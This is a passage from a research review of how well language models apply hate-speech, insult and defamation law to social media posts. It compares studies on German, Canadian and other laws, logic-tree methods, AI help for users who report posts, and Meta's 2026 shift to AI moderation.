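Only about four of the 425 abusive or insulting tweets were punishable. A model that recognised abuse perfectly and treated all of it as criminal would have a precision of less than 1% on these tweets.

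The share would probably be somewhat higher under section 130(1), because the EU standard is a minimum and German law also protects other sections of the population, such as refugees. One post in the dataset calls for left-wingers to be shot. It is labelled not punishable because the EU standard doesn't cover political groups, but a German court might decide otherwise. But the scheme omits the public peace requirement, which would exclude some posts that the scheme counts as punishable.

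The low figure for posts from court decisions is surprising, because someone had considered these posts worth taking to court. Some of the cases may have concerned other offences or ended in acquittal. The scheme may also miss posts that a court would punish.

Two laypeople labelled the full dataset with the scheme, and their kappa for "punishable" was only 0.33. They agreed fairly well on whether a post incited violence (0.56) but hardly at all on whether it incited hatred (0.11). Very few posts incited hatred, so a few disagreements could have lowered that kappa a lot. But incitement to hatred is also harder for laypeople to recognise than a call to burn down a building, because the line between contempt and hatred comes from court decisions that few laypeople have read.

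### From the constitution to case law

Ludwig and colleagues tested how much legal information a language model needs. They used 150 of the invented posts and four models from 2024: Command R+, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Qwen 2. In the most abstract prompt, they asked only whether Article 5(1) of the constitution covered the post, without quoting the article. Other prompts gave the number or text of section 130(1), or a simplified version. The most detailed prompts split the decision into separate questions about the target and the conduct, and added definitions from court decisions, examples with their correct labels, or both.

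The researchers wrote six versions of each instruction and averaged the results. The table shows each model's kappa with the legal experts.

| Legal information in the prompt | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the free-speech article | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Text of the free-speech article | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Number of section 130(1) | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
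| Text of section 130(1) | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Simplified text | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Text, with advice to consider target and conduct first | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Separate questions | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Separate questions and court definitions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Examples only | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Separate questions, definitions and examples | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

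The models' best kappa was 0.41, which two of them reached with prompts that contained no legal text. This falls between the results for laypeople with and without the scheme, and is far below the experts' 0.79. With only 150 posts, a kappa of 0.41 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Still, the table shows no steady improvement as the prompts become more detailed.

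On the separate questions, Qwen 2 was fairly good at identifying the group a post was aimed at, with a kappa of 0.51, and at recognising calls for violence, with 0.68 when it had the court definition. For incitement to hatred, neither it nor Command R+ scored above 0.05 with any prompt. Zufall and colleagues found the same strengths and weaknesses in laypeople. Adding examples to the prompt sometimes made results worse because the models refused to answer when it contained more hate speech.

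### Contradictions and wrong section numbers

A model with a kappa of 0.41 could still have understood some of the law, so Ludwig and colleagues checked whether each model's answers about free speech were consistent with its answers about section 130(1). If free speech covers a post, the post can't also be punishable, so they counted it as a contradiction if a model said that a post was both. They also counted it as a contradiction if a model said that a post was neither.

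When given only the numbers of the two provisions, Command R+ contradicted itself on 60% of posts and Qwen 2 on 27%. When given the full texts, they did so on 34% and 38%, respectively. These figures may be too high, because a post can lack free-speech protection without being incitement to hatred. German courts don't protect every false factual claim, and a post can break a different law. However, these explanations would rarely apply to posts written to resemble incitement to hatred.

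In the other, more damaging check, Ludwig and colleagues asked the models whether the same posts were criminal under sections unrelated to hate speech: 123 (trespassing), 324 (water pollution), and 400 and 1000, which don't exist. A model that used the section number would answer "no" every time, and its kappa with the experts' decisions on section 130(1) would be about zero.

| Section named in the prompt | Command R+ | Qwen 2 |
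|---|---|---|
| 130(1), incitement to hatred | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 123, trespassing | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 324, water pollution | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 400, doesn't exist | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 1000, doesn't exist | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Command R+'s judgments on incitement to hatred matched the experts' more closely when the prompt named the law on trespassing than when it named the correct law. The models must have been judging whether a post seemed criminal in general, with little regard to the section number. They may have treated the wrong number as a mistake and answered the question the user seemed to be asking. That might be helpful in a chat, but it means that a good score with the right number isn't evidence of legal knowledge.

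The two models responded differently when given the text of the wrong section. Command R+'s scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.07, so its answers evidently reflected the fact that a law on trespassing didn't cover the posts. Qwen 2 still scored between 0.16 and 0.34, about as well as with the right text. A platform that wants a model to apply a statute should therefore at least put the statute in the prompt, and then test the model with a different statute.

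### Newer models and the same law

Von Cossel tested newer models on 868 posts from Zufall and colleagues' dataset on which the two lay annotators had agreed. When the prompt only named section 130(1), all six models caught at least 89% of the punishable posts, but their precision was between 0.28 and 0.37. GPT‑5 mini, for example, had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.33. These scores imply that about 79 posts counted as punishable, and that GPT‑5 mini would have caught 77 of them and wrongly flagged about 155 others.

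A longer prompt with the full statute, definitions of its elements and an explanation of how they fit together did not reliably improve the results. Mistral Large's precision rose from 0.35 to 0.49, but its recall fell from 0.89 to 0.69. GPT‑5 mini's precision fell to 0.29. The models' results were similar on 102 posts that a legal expert had labelled, although only nine of those posts were punishable.

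Von Cossel attributes the wrongful flags to "scope drift", in which a model treats offensive speech as illegal. For instance, most of the models flagged posts that denied the Holocaust. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, but under a different part of section 130, and the prompt covered only section 130(1). The older models similarly disregarded the section number, though the posts here were at least close to the relevant law.

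The labels make the exact figures uncertain. Von Cossel's reference set has about twice the share of punishable posts that Zufall and colleagues reported for the whole dataset, so the two papers evidently use different thresholds for what is punishable. Most of the labels come from laypeople, who had agreed poorly with each other about incitement to hatred. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the company behind a competing method, which combines separate answers in a logic tree and had much higher precision with some of the models. None of the six models is among the strongest available now. But the wrongful flags are so numerous, and so similar across models from several companies, that small changes to the labels wouldn't remove them.

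### Eleven definitions from Canada and social media

*Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) compares legal and platform rules using eleven definitions of hate speech: two from the Canadian Criminal Code, four from the human rights codes of Canadian provinces and territories, and five from social media policies. The criminal offences are the most serious, such as advocating genocide or inciting hatred in a way likely to lead to a breach of the peace. The human rights codes cover statements likely to expose people to hatred or contempt, and violations usually lead to compensation instead of prison. The platform policies describe similar conduct but protect different groups, with some including veterans or people with serious diseases.

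Ten law students labelled 488 posts, most of which earlier projects had rated as toxic. At least three students judged each post, and the majority decided. Only 22 posts (4.5%) met any of the eleven definitions, and another 28 were unclear. In one post, a user asked how anyone could give a loan to a person "who can be deported at will". It had been labelled hate speech in an earlier dataset, but the students considered it discriminatory rather than hateful in the legal sense, because it didn't directly insult or dehumanise immigrants.

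The low figure is surprising because five of the definitions are platform policies, which usually prohibit more than the law does. The students may have read the policies as narrowly as they would a statute, and a platform's own moderators might have flagged more content.

Because there were so few violations, the researchers had the students edit harmless posts until they broke a rule, for example by replacing "jerk" with a slur. They also added many obviously innocent posts. GPT‑4, the best model, correctly classified 92.5% of the final set as "violates", "doesn't violate" or "unclear". About 91% of the posts were innocent, so a program that never flagged anything would have done almost as well. GPT‑4's macro-F1, which gives the three answers equal weight, was only 0.41.

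GPT‑4's explanations were worse than its verdicts. One user wrote that women are objects and that a man could just buy another. GPT‑4 correctly flagged the post but cited the law against advocating genocide as well as the one against promoting hatred. The extra citation would be a serious mistake for a prosecutor, though it might not matter to a platform that only wants to remove the post.

Even with a newer model, a correct flag in this test would not show whether the user had committed a crime or only broken one website's terms, because a post counted as a violation if it met any one of the eleven definitions.

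### When legal experts disagree

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, found much less agreement among people with legal or criminological training than the prosecutors showed (kappa 0.79). They gave 100 hateful tweets about immigrants and women to a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law. Each spent about ten hours judging whether the tweets could be prosecuted under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom.

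| Law | Average kappa | All three would prosecute | Two would | One would | None would |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.19 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.42 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 0.43 | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 |

Under Greek law, at least one expert would have prosecuted 52 of the tweets, but all three would have prosecuted only four. A model that always gave the experts' majority view would match a randomly chosen expert on 84% of tweets under Greek law and 89% under each of the other two laws.

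One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two of the experts saw no clear racial motive in it. The third considered the date, the political climate and the reference to a wall on the Mexican border, and judged the tweet prosecutable. Korre and colleagues don't think either side was necessarily wrong, because nobody had told the experts whether to consider the political background. The hardest question was usually whether a tweet could incite violence, which is difficult to tell without knowing who read it.

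Several differences between the studies could explain why the prosecutors agreed with each other so much more. They specialised in online crime, worked in the same office and applied a law they used professionally. Korre and colleagues' experts were early in their careers and read three countries' laws in English translation. The posts the prosecutors assessed were also written to resemble incitement to hatred, while the tweets came from a general collection. The low kappas are therefore weak evidence of how much judges would disagree, but they are a reason for caution about datasets that rely on a few people with law degrees.

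Korre and colleagues scored each tweet from 0 to 3 by the number of experts who would prosecute, which preserved the experts' disagreement instead of reducing it to one verdict. They then measured how far the models' answers were from that score.

Without examples, two models from 2024, Qwen2 and Llama 3, did worse than always answering "not prosecutable". Their average error was between 1.07 and 1.94 points, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for the constant answer. Adding the text of the law reduced the error in three of six comparisons and increased it in the other three. Examples helped much more. With the other 99 tweets and their scores in the prompt, Qwen2's error fell to about 0.7 under each law, roughly the same as always answering "not prosecutable".

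### Insult and defamation at GermEval 2026

Newer evidence comes from the 2026 edition of GermEval, a competition in German language processing. KONVENS's *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials* (2026) lists a task on sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code. Section 185 covers insults, which are usually opinions. Section 186 covers damaging factual claims that nobody can prove, and section 187 covers claims that the speaker knows are false. The task uses tweets from a right-wing extremist network, and 12.7% of the 3,263 in the training set count as criminal.

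The labels follow a six-step scheme that Zufall and other colleagues published in 2019. An annotator asks:

1. Does the tweet target a living person or a specific group?
2. Does it disparage them?
3. Is it a factual claim or an opinion?
4. If it is an opinion, is it a taboo-breaking insult meant only to defame? Then it is punishable.
5. Does it contribute to a debate of public interest? Then it usually isn't.
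6. Does it go beyond plausible criticism, mainly to offend? Then it usually is.

The last three questions reduce the balance between free speech and a person's honour to yes-or-no answers. Where the answers conflict, a judge would weigh the circumstances, which the scheme does not do. It also does not decide factual claims, because a court would need evidence about whether they are true. No model could decide from the text alone whether a tweet accusing a mayor of theft is defamatory.

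Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested whether legal information helped four open-weight models classify tweets as criminal or lawful. They gave the models the section titles, a description of the offences, all six steps in one prompt, or each step in a separate prompt. The models' average macro-F1 was 0.53 with the titles, 0.57 with the description, 0.56 with the steps in one prompt and 0.59 with the steps in separate prompts. Eight labelled examples raised the average from 0.50 to 0.57, and choosing them for their similarity to the tweet rather than at random made little difference.

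GPT‑5.5 showed the largest difference. With only the section titles, it scored 0.44, below the 0.47 a program would get by never flagging anything. With separate steps and similar examples, it scored 0.72. Gnadt and colleagues changed the legal information and the examples at the same time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the gain.

These results seem to contradict those of Ludwig and colleagues, whose models did no better with detailed legal information. The newer models may be better at using it, but the labels also differ. GermEval's come from the six-step scheme, so a prompt that contains the steps gives the model the procedure the annotators followed. The prosecutors in the earlier study used their own training instead of a scheme. The improvement may therefore show that newer models can follow an annotation manual. That is useful, but it doesn't show that they would reach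 the same decisions as a prosecutor.

The choice of model mattered more than anything in the prompt. The best configuration in the main experiments used a version of Gemma 4 and scored 0.73. It caught 74% of the criminal tweets, but more than half of the tweets it flagged were lawful. The best configurations of the other three models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminal tweets. Gnadt and colleagues conclude that such models are suitable for choosing which posts a person should check, but not for moderating alone.

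The winning team did better by training its models. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.83 on the 577 hidden test tweets. The team trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on the labelled tweets and on extra criminal examples that GPT‑5.4 had written, then combined the votes of nine trained versions. Training beat prompting for every model the team tried. For the largest, with 128 billion parameters, the difference on this task was 13 points.

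The team chose models and training methods that tended to make different mistakes. In tests on the training data, removing three of the nine voters lowered the defamation score by 3.6 points, though some of that loss may come from having fewer votes.

A new court ruling could require new labels and retraining, and the trained models may also have learned patterns specific to Twitter. A program that simply copied the label of the most similar training tweet scored 0.64, better than most of the prompts that Gnadt and colleagues tried with the three weaker models. The program was given no legal rules, so many of the tweets must share wording. Copying labels this way would probably fail on another platform.

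German prosecutors usually act on insults and defamation only if the victim asks them to. Software that finds insulting or defamatory posts is therefore less useful to them than software that finds incitement to hatred, which they must pursue without being asked.

### Helping users report illegal posts

A model can also help the person who reports a post. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal, which most users are not trained to do. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, built an imitation of Facebook's reporting form and tested it with 450 people in Germany. Each person saw a feed of twelve posts, of which ten were harmless and two were illegal under the same German provision. For some participants, that provision was section 130.

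A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each participant with AI got correct advice about one illegal post and wrong advice, planted by the researchers, about the other. The study therefore measures how people respond to advice, not how often a model is wrong.

| Advice | Chose the right provision when the advice was right | Chose the right provision when it was wrong |
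|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The small difference when the advice was right could be due to chance, but the difference when it was wrong is far too large for that. Wrong advice misled people most often when it was plausible, such as section 111 (incitement to commit crimes) when the right answer was section 130. Completely irrelevant suggestions did less harm because people noticed them.

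If the percentages in the table hold generally, a single suggestion leads to more correct reports than the arguments do only when the model is right more than about 86% of the time. Decisions were a little faster with a single suggestion, taking a median of 204 seconds, compared with 236 with the arguments.

Two raters found no reliable difference in quality between the explanations written by users who had either kind of AI help and those written by users without AI. Seeing arguments on both sides also did not make users more restrained. When the wrong advice pointed to an overly broad provision, 92% of users who saw both sides asked for a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be chance.

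The study can't show whether AI advice would lead people to report lawful posts, because the harmless posts were easy to recognise and the researchers excluded participants who reported them. This gap is significant because the models that von Cossel tested erred mainly by flagging offensive but lawful posts. A user who already thinks a post is hateful, and then reads a confident but mistaken explanation of why it is a crime, may be even less likely to notice that it is lawful.

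## Splitting a law into yes-or-no elements

When von Cossel asked models directly whether a post was punishable, they caught nearly all the punishable posts but wrongly flagged about two lawful posts for each punishable one. A conviction requires every element of the offence to be met, so one remedy is to ask the model about each element separately and use ordinary software to combine the answers into a verdict. In the same paper, von Cossel tests a commercial version of this method, called Rulemapping.

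### How a logic tree works

A lawyer first draws the law as a tree. The root is the question to be decided, such as whether a post is punishable, and the branches divide it into smaller and smaller questions, ending in leaves. For each leaf, the lawyer writes short guidance based on court decisions and legal commentaries, and a language model uses it to answer yes or no. Software then works back from the leaves to the root with fixed logic, so the model never decides whether the post is punishable. AND requires every answer below it to be yes, OR requires at least one, and NOT reverses an answer.

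The forum's rule on slurs would make a small tree. A post breaks the rule if

contains a slur AND NOT (repeats it to report or condemn its use AND makes that purpose clear)

For the bus-stop post, all three answers are yes, so the exception in brackets holds. NOT reverses that result, and the post stays up. A model that gives the slur heavy weight still can't skip the exception, because the software prompts it to check the exception every time.

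Some leaves don't need a language model. For example, software can work out from two dates whether the time limit for a prosecution has passed. According to *Drag-and-Drop Law*, a profile by SPRIND, a German federal innovation agency, the law professor Stephan Breidenbach began drawing these trees for students about 25 years ago. His company later used them in mass litigation, including the lawsuits over diesel emissions, and added language models in 2023.

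*Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method that LinkedIn's engineers developed for platform rules. It splits an advertising policy into 18 questions. One asks whether the post promotes or sells illegal or regulated goods, and the other 17 each cover a category, such as gambling or prescription drugs. A post is spam if the answers to the general question and at least one category question are yes. To allow cryptocurrency advertisements, the platform deletes one question.

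Mullick and colleagues compared this with ordinary classifiers trained only on the labels "spam" and "clear". With precision fixed at 95%, splitting raised average recall from 41% to 48%. For categories the models hadn't seen in training, recall rose from 11% to 34%. The models were small and needed training on labelled posts. The split version also learned which category each spam post belonged to, so some of the gain may come from the more detailed labels.

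The questions also have to cover how the elements relate to each other. In the LinkedIn team's example of a hate-speech policy, one question asks whether a post mentions hateful speech and others ask whether it mentions race, ethnicity or another trait. The bus-stop post could get a yes to both kinds of question and count as hate speech, because no question asks whether the user is the one attacking the group.

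### A post that fails on one element

Von Cossel illustrates the method with the post that calls for German "potatoes" to be wiped out. The tree covers the first variant of section 130(1), which concerns incitement to hatred and calls for violent or arbitrary measures. It has three conditions joined by AND, and two of them divide further:

| Condition | Leaves | Result for this post |
|---|---|---|
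| Attacking action | Incites hatred OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures | Yes: it calls for a people to be wiped out |
| Suited to disturbing the public peace | A single question | No: Germans are the majority and face no realistic threat of exclusion |
| Protected target | A national, racial, religious or ethnic group OR a section of the population OR an individual attacked for belonging to one | Yes: Germans are a national group, and also a section of the population because about 10% of residents aren't German |

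The software combines yes, no and yes with AND, and the result is no. The call for violence is about as extreme as it could be, but the software doesn't weigh the conditions against each other, so a strong yes can't make up for the missing element. Leaves joined by OR need only one yes. If the model had decided the post didn't incite hatred, the call for violence would still have satisfied the first condition.

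The statute's other variant, on insults that violate human dignity, also requires a threat to the public peace, so the post isn't punishable under it either.

Von Cossel calls this a contested case, and the verdict depends entirely on how the lawyer who writes the guidance understands "public peace". A lawyer who thought such a post could disturb the peace even when it attacks a majority would write different guidance, and the same tree would then classify the post as punishable. Splitting the law shows which words are in dispute, but it doesn't make them clearer, whereas rewriting a rule can.

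### Six models and three methods

Von Cossel compared the tree with the bare question, which only named section 130(1), and with the long prompt, which explained the law. All six models judged the same 868 posts with each method. The long prompt and the tree used the same legal material, but the long prompt told the model to write a legal opinion that took each element in turn, while the tree asked about the elements separately.

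| Model | Precision, bare question | Recall, bare question | Precision, long prompt | Recall, long prompt | Precision, tree | Recall, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT‑4o | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT‑o1 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
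| GPT‑5 mini | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

About 79 of the posts counted as punishable. With the bare question, GPT‑4o caught about 72 of them and wrongly flagged about 123 lawful posts. With the tree, it caught 66 and wrongly flagged about 14. For most purposes, the large drop in wrongful flags far outweighs missing six more punishable posts.

The long prompt didn't produce this gain. With it, GPT‑4o caught 78 punishable posts but wrongly flagged about 151 lawful ones, more than with the bare question, so the legal information alone evidently wasn't enough. One likely reason is that a model writing an opinion can doubt that an element is met and still conclude that such a hateful post must be illegal, whereas the software treats the post as not punishable if any required element is missing.

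The tree worked badly with some models. GPT‑5 mini caught only about 11 of the 79 punishable posts, and gpt-oss-120b caught about half. DeepSeek V3 still flagged more lawful posts than punishable ones. The six models had given similar results when asked the bare question.

Von Cossel suggests that models trained to reason may do worse when someone else dictates the steps, but GPT‑o1, also a reasoning model, did nearly as well as GPT‑4o. The tree was originally developed with GPT‑4o, so its guidance may suit some models better than others, although Mistral Large did best. A platform that replaces its model therefore has to test the whole tree again, even if the law and the guidance haven't changed.

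A legal expert labelled 102 posts and found nine of them punishable. GPT‑4o with the tree caught eight of the nine and wrongly flagged five lawful posts, for a precision of 0.62. With the bare question, it caught all nine but wrongly flagged 16. GPT‑5 mini flagged only one post, which was lawful. Each correct flag changes recall by 11 percentage points, so this test is weak evidence of which model is best. The drop in GPT‑4o's wrongful flags is more reliable because it is based on 93 lawful posts.

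### Reasons for caution

Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, which sells the method and has a patent application pending. The company raised €12 million in April 2025 from investors including SPRIND, according to the agency's *SCALING REGULATORY AI ALLEVIATES BUREAUCRATIC BURDEN* (2025). The experiment ran on the company's software, but von Cossel published every model's decisions, so other researchers who obtain the posts can check the scores.

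Leaving out the 132 posts on which the lay annotators disagreed probably made the task easier. The expert's set still included posts of that kind. Using the tree, GPT‑4o wrongly flagged 5.4% of the lawful posts in that set, compared with about 1.8% in the main test. Precision fell from 0.83 to 0.62. The share of punishable posts was almost the same in both sets, so it can't explain the drop. Harder posts may explain it, but GPT‑4o wrongly flagged only five posts in the expert's set, so the drop could also be due to chance.

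The reference labels are a more serious problem. A fixed formula derived each verdict, including the expert's, from separate answers about the target and the conduct, so nobody judged directly whether the posts were punishable. The tree closely resembles this procedure, which may give it an advantage over the other methods. The long prompt described similar steps without any reliable benefit, so the definitions alone can't explain such an advantage. But it could still matter that software combined the answers in both the tree and the labelling.

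The scheme also differs from the law in ways that could lower the tree's score. Because Zufall and colleagues left out the public peace condition, their formula makes the post about German potatoes punishable, so a model that followed von Cossel's own analysis of the post would be marked wrong. The tree could also be marked wrong for flagging attacks on groups that German law protects but the scheme does not.

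The experiment also can't show which part of the method helps. The tree differs from the long prompt both in asking about each element separately and in combining the answers with software. A fairer comparison would add a single prompt in which the model answers all the questions at once and software combines the answers. If that worked as well, a platform could avoid most of the extra calls to the model. The tree's author also spent several hours refining it on test cases, and the paper describes no similar effort to improve the wording of the long prompt.

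### Why an earlier test found no benefit

Ludwig and colleagues had also split section 130(1) into separate questions, but their models did no better than when given only the section number. GPT‑4o's scores with the bare question correspond to a kappa of about 0.45 with the reference labels, close to the earlier study's best result of 0.41. With the tree, GPT‑4o's kappa rises to about 0.81.

Some of the difference comes from the models. GPT‑4o and Mistral Large may be better at answering narrow legal questions than the models in the earlier study, though all of them date from 2024, so age alone isn't the reason. Splitting a question doesn't help if the model can't answer the parts, and the earlier models had kappas close to zero on insults and slander as well as on incitement to hatred.

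Combining the answers can make this worse. The earlier scheme counted a post as punishable if it contained any one of five kinds of conduct against a protected group. Suppose a model judges calls for violence perfectly but wrongly answers yes to each of the other four questions for 10% of harmless posts. If those errors are independent, it will find punishable conduct in 34% of harmless posts. The earlier scheme also had no question about the public peace. Von Cossel's tree has one, so it can still classify a post as not punishable after the model has misjudged the conduct.

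The studies also gave the models different guidance. The earlier study's basic version asked the questions without defining the legal terms. Adding definitions from court decisions raised kappa for all four models, but only one of them then did better than it had with only the section number. Every leaf in von Cossel's tree came with guidance, and von Cossel had refined the tree on about 50 other posts.

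A fixed rule also produced the verdict in the earlier study's version with separate questions, so the important difference may not be whether software or the model combines the answers. But that version included the model's earlier answers in each new prompt, so a mistake about the target could influence the answer about the conduct.

Finally, the two studies used different sets of posts and different labels. The earlier study compared the models with prosecutors on 150 invented posts. Von Cossel's set includes those posts, but also hundreds of ordinary and merely insulting tweets, which are easier to clear, and its labels come from a scheme much like the tree. Researchers with access to the prosecutors' decisions on the invented posts could check how well the tree matches those decisions.

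Other tests have had mixed results:

- In 2022, Zufall and colleagues trained small classifiers on their dataset. Predicting the elements separately and combining them gave an F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.39 for predicting the verdict directly. But precision fell from 0.69 to 0.41 while recall rose from 0.28 to 0.43, the opposite of what happened with von Cossel's tree.
- Ludwig and Altmann (2025), in *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, had three models sort 200 German posts by whether and how they attacked the democratic order. The average F1 was 0.38 with a plain description of the categories, 0.47 with separate questions, 0.53 when the model reasoned step by step in one prompt and 0.54 when the description came with solved examples.
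- In Gnadt and colleagues' test on insult and defamation, three of four open-weight models did better with separate questions than with all the steps in one prompt. The exception was the strongest, a version of Gemma 4, whose average macro-F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.69.

Ludwig and Altmann got better results from a step-by-step prompt than from separate questions, but von Cossel's similar long prompt wrongly flagged more posts than the tree with every model. This suggests that no single way of dividing up the work is best for every task and model. Some errors persist however the prompt is organised. Every model and method in Ludwig and Altmann's test misclassified "Someone should shoot him!" as an attack on the state, though nothing in the post shows that "he" is a politician. Separate questions can't correct that error if the model assumes the missing fact when it answers one of them.

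### What a tree costs

The tree for section 130(1) took about eight hours to make. A legal researcher who had experience with formal rules but no special knowledge of this offence spent about three hours reading the law, dividing it into questions and writing the guidance. Refining the tree on the 50 test posts took another four to five hours.

That is little work for a single law, but section 130 alone has seven more subsections, and a large platform has to deal with many laws in many countries. At eight hours each, trees for 20 offences in each of the EU's 27 countries would take 4,320 hours, or more than two years of one lawyer's work. A large company could easily pay for this. Finding people who know each country's case law might be harder, and someone has to keep the guidance up to date. When a court redefines a term, the lawyer can edit only the guidance for one leaf.

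Errors are a bigger concern, because one wrong no on a required element makes the model miss a punishable post. If a model recognises each of three required elements in 95% of punishable posts, and its errors are independent, it will find all three in only 86% of those posts. At 90% per element, the figure falls to 73%. GPT‑5 mini's recall of 0.14 could result from recognising each of the three only about half the time, or from almost always answering no to one of them.

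Von Cossel acknowledges this weakness and suggests replacing the yes-or-no answers with probabilities, possibly based on votes among several models. A platform could also send a lawyer any post that fails on just one element. The post about German potatoes would then reach someone who could judge whether the guidance on public peace was right. Without such a check, a mistake in the guidance affects every similar post. Von Cossel also points out that the tree only moves bias into its designer's choices.

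The tree records which element decided the case. A user who appeals can dispute that element instead of arguing with a general verdict of "illegal", and a reviewer can see which guidance the model applied. But the record doesn't show why the model answered yes or no at a particular leaf, so the reviewer still has to read the post.

### A broad screen before the tree

Most posts have nothing to do with the law in question, so running every post through a tree would be wasteful. Mullick and colleagues therefore ask LinkedIn's general question about selling regulated goods first, and continue to the 17 categories only if the answer is yes. If three of 100 posts get a yes, the model answers 151 questions instead of 1,800.

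Von Cossel proposes a similar arrangement for criminal law. A capable model given only the bare question would screen all the posts, the tree would check the posts the model flagged, and a legal expert would review those that remained. The bare question suits the first stage because it misses very little, and the tree can correct its many wrong flags.

The experiment tested the two methods separately, but its error rates allow a rough estimate of how they would work together. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are punishable. DeepSeek V3 with the bare question would flag about 26,500 posts, including practically all the punishable ones. If GPT‑4o then answered the six leaf questions in the example tree about each flagged post, the two models would answer about 259,000 questions in total, compared with 600,000 if every post went through the tree.

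The experts would receive about 835 punishable posts and up to 1,760 lawful ones. Precision would be about 0.32 instead of 0.83, because punishable posts are much rarer here than in the experiment. It might be higher in practice, since the lawful posts in the dataset include many insults and are harder to judge than those in an ordinary feed. Even at 0.32, the experts would read about 2,600 posts instead of 26,500. But they would see none of the 165 punishable posts that the tree had rejected unless the platform also gave them a sample of rejected posts.

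This works only if the screen has very high recall, because posts it misses never reach the tree. If GPT‑4o did both jobs, it would miss about seven of the experiment's 79 punishable posts with the bare question and 13 with the tree. Recall for the two stages together would be 0.84 if the 13 included all seven, but only 0.75 if the two sets had no posts in common.

The screen is unnecessary when people have already picked out the difficult cases. Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute over a platform's decision to a certified independent body. SPRIND reports that one such body uses Rulemapping to give its lawyers a proposed decision. The lawyers have good reason to check the answer at each leaf, especially when a dispute depends on a single element, because Von Cossel found that GPT‑4o made about 27 errors on 868 posts even with the tree. Those results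 don't support what a managing director of the company told SPRIND, that combining a language model with a rule map is the only way to get the correct answer from AI without hallucination.

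## Evidence from systems in use on platforms

A dispute body decides only the cases that users bring to it. Meta uses language models on a far larger scale, and during 2026 it has given them much of the moderation work that people used to do on Facebook and Instagram. Outsiders can't see the posts and the decisions together, so they have to rely on Meta's own figures, accounts by its staff, its published research and the disclosures that EU law requires.

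### Meta's rollout in 2026

Meta had used simpler AI for years and paid companies such as Accenture for human moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In 2025, it began using language models to clear posts it was "highly confident" broke no rule, so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes the company as saying the models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas". Later that year, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* described a test in which the models detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than either its existing software or its reviewers did.

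Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Each system would take over only after it consistently outperformed the current methods. Meta reported that in early tests, the new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while it had previously covered about 80 languages.

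Most of Meta's examples concerned deception, such as fake shops, hijacked accounts and people posing as celebrities. Whether an account belongs to a singer is a question of fact that someone can usually check. None of the examples concerned hateful conduct or harassment, where annotators often disagree about what the rule means. Good results on impersonation are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge a case like the bus-stop post.

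The change went faster than the announcement suggested. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of the requests for human review, and that Meta planned to cut human review of some kinds of content by more than 90% by the end of the year. The newspaper spoke to four people with knowledge of the plans, according to 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of the report. Half of review requests is much less than half of all moderation decisions, because software had long made many decisions without human review. But the posts sent for review probably include more of the difficult ones.

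Some Meta employees thought the rollout was too fast. They told the Financial Times that the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that the company had too few ways to measure performance, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta rejected the criticism. It also denied that the aim was to save money, though the newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year.

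During its rollout of AI moderation, Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Good test results for Gemini may not carry over to Muse Spark.

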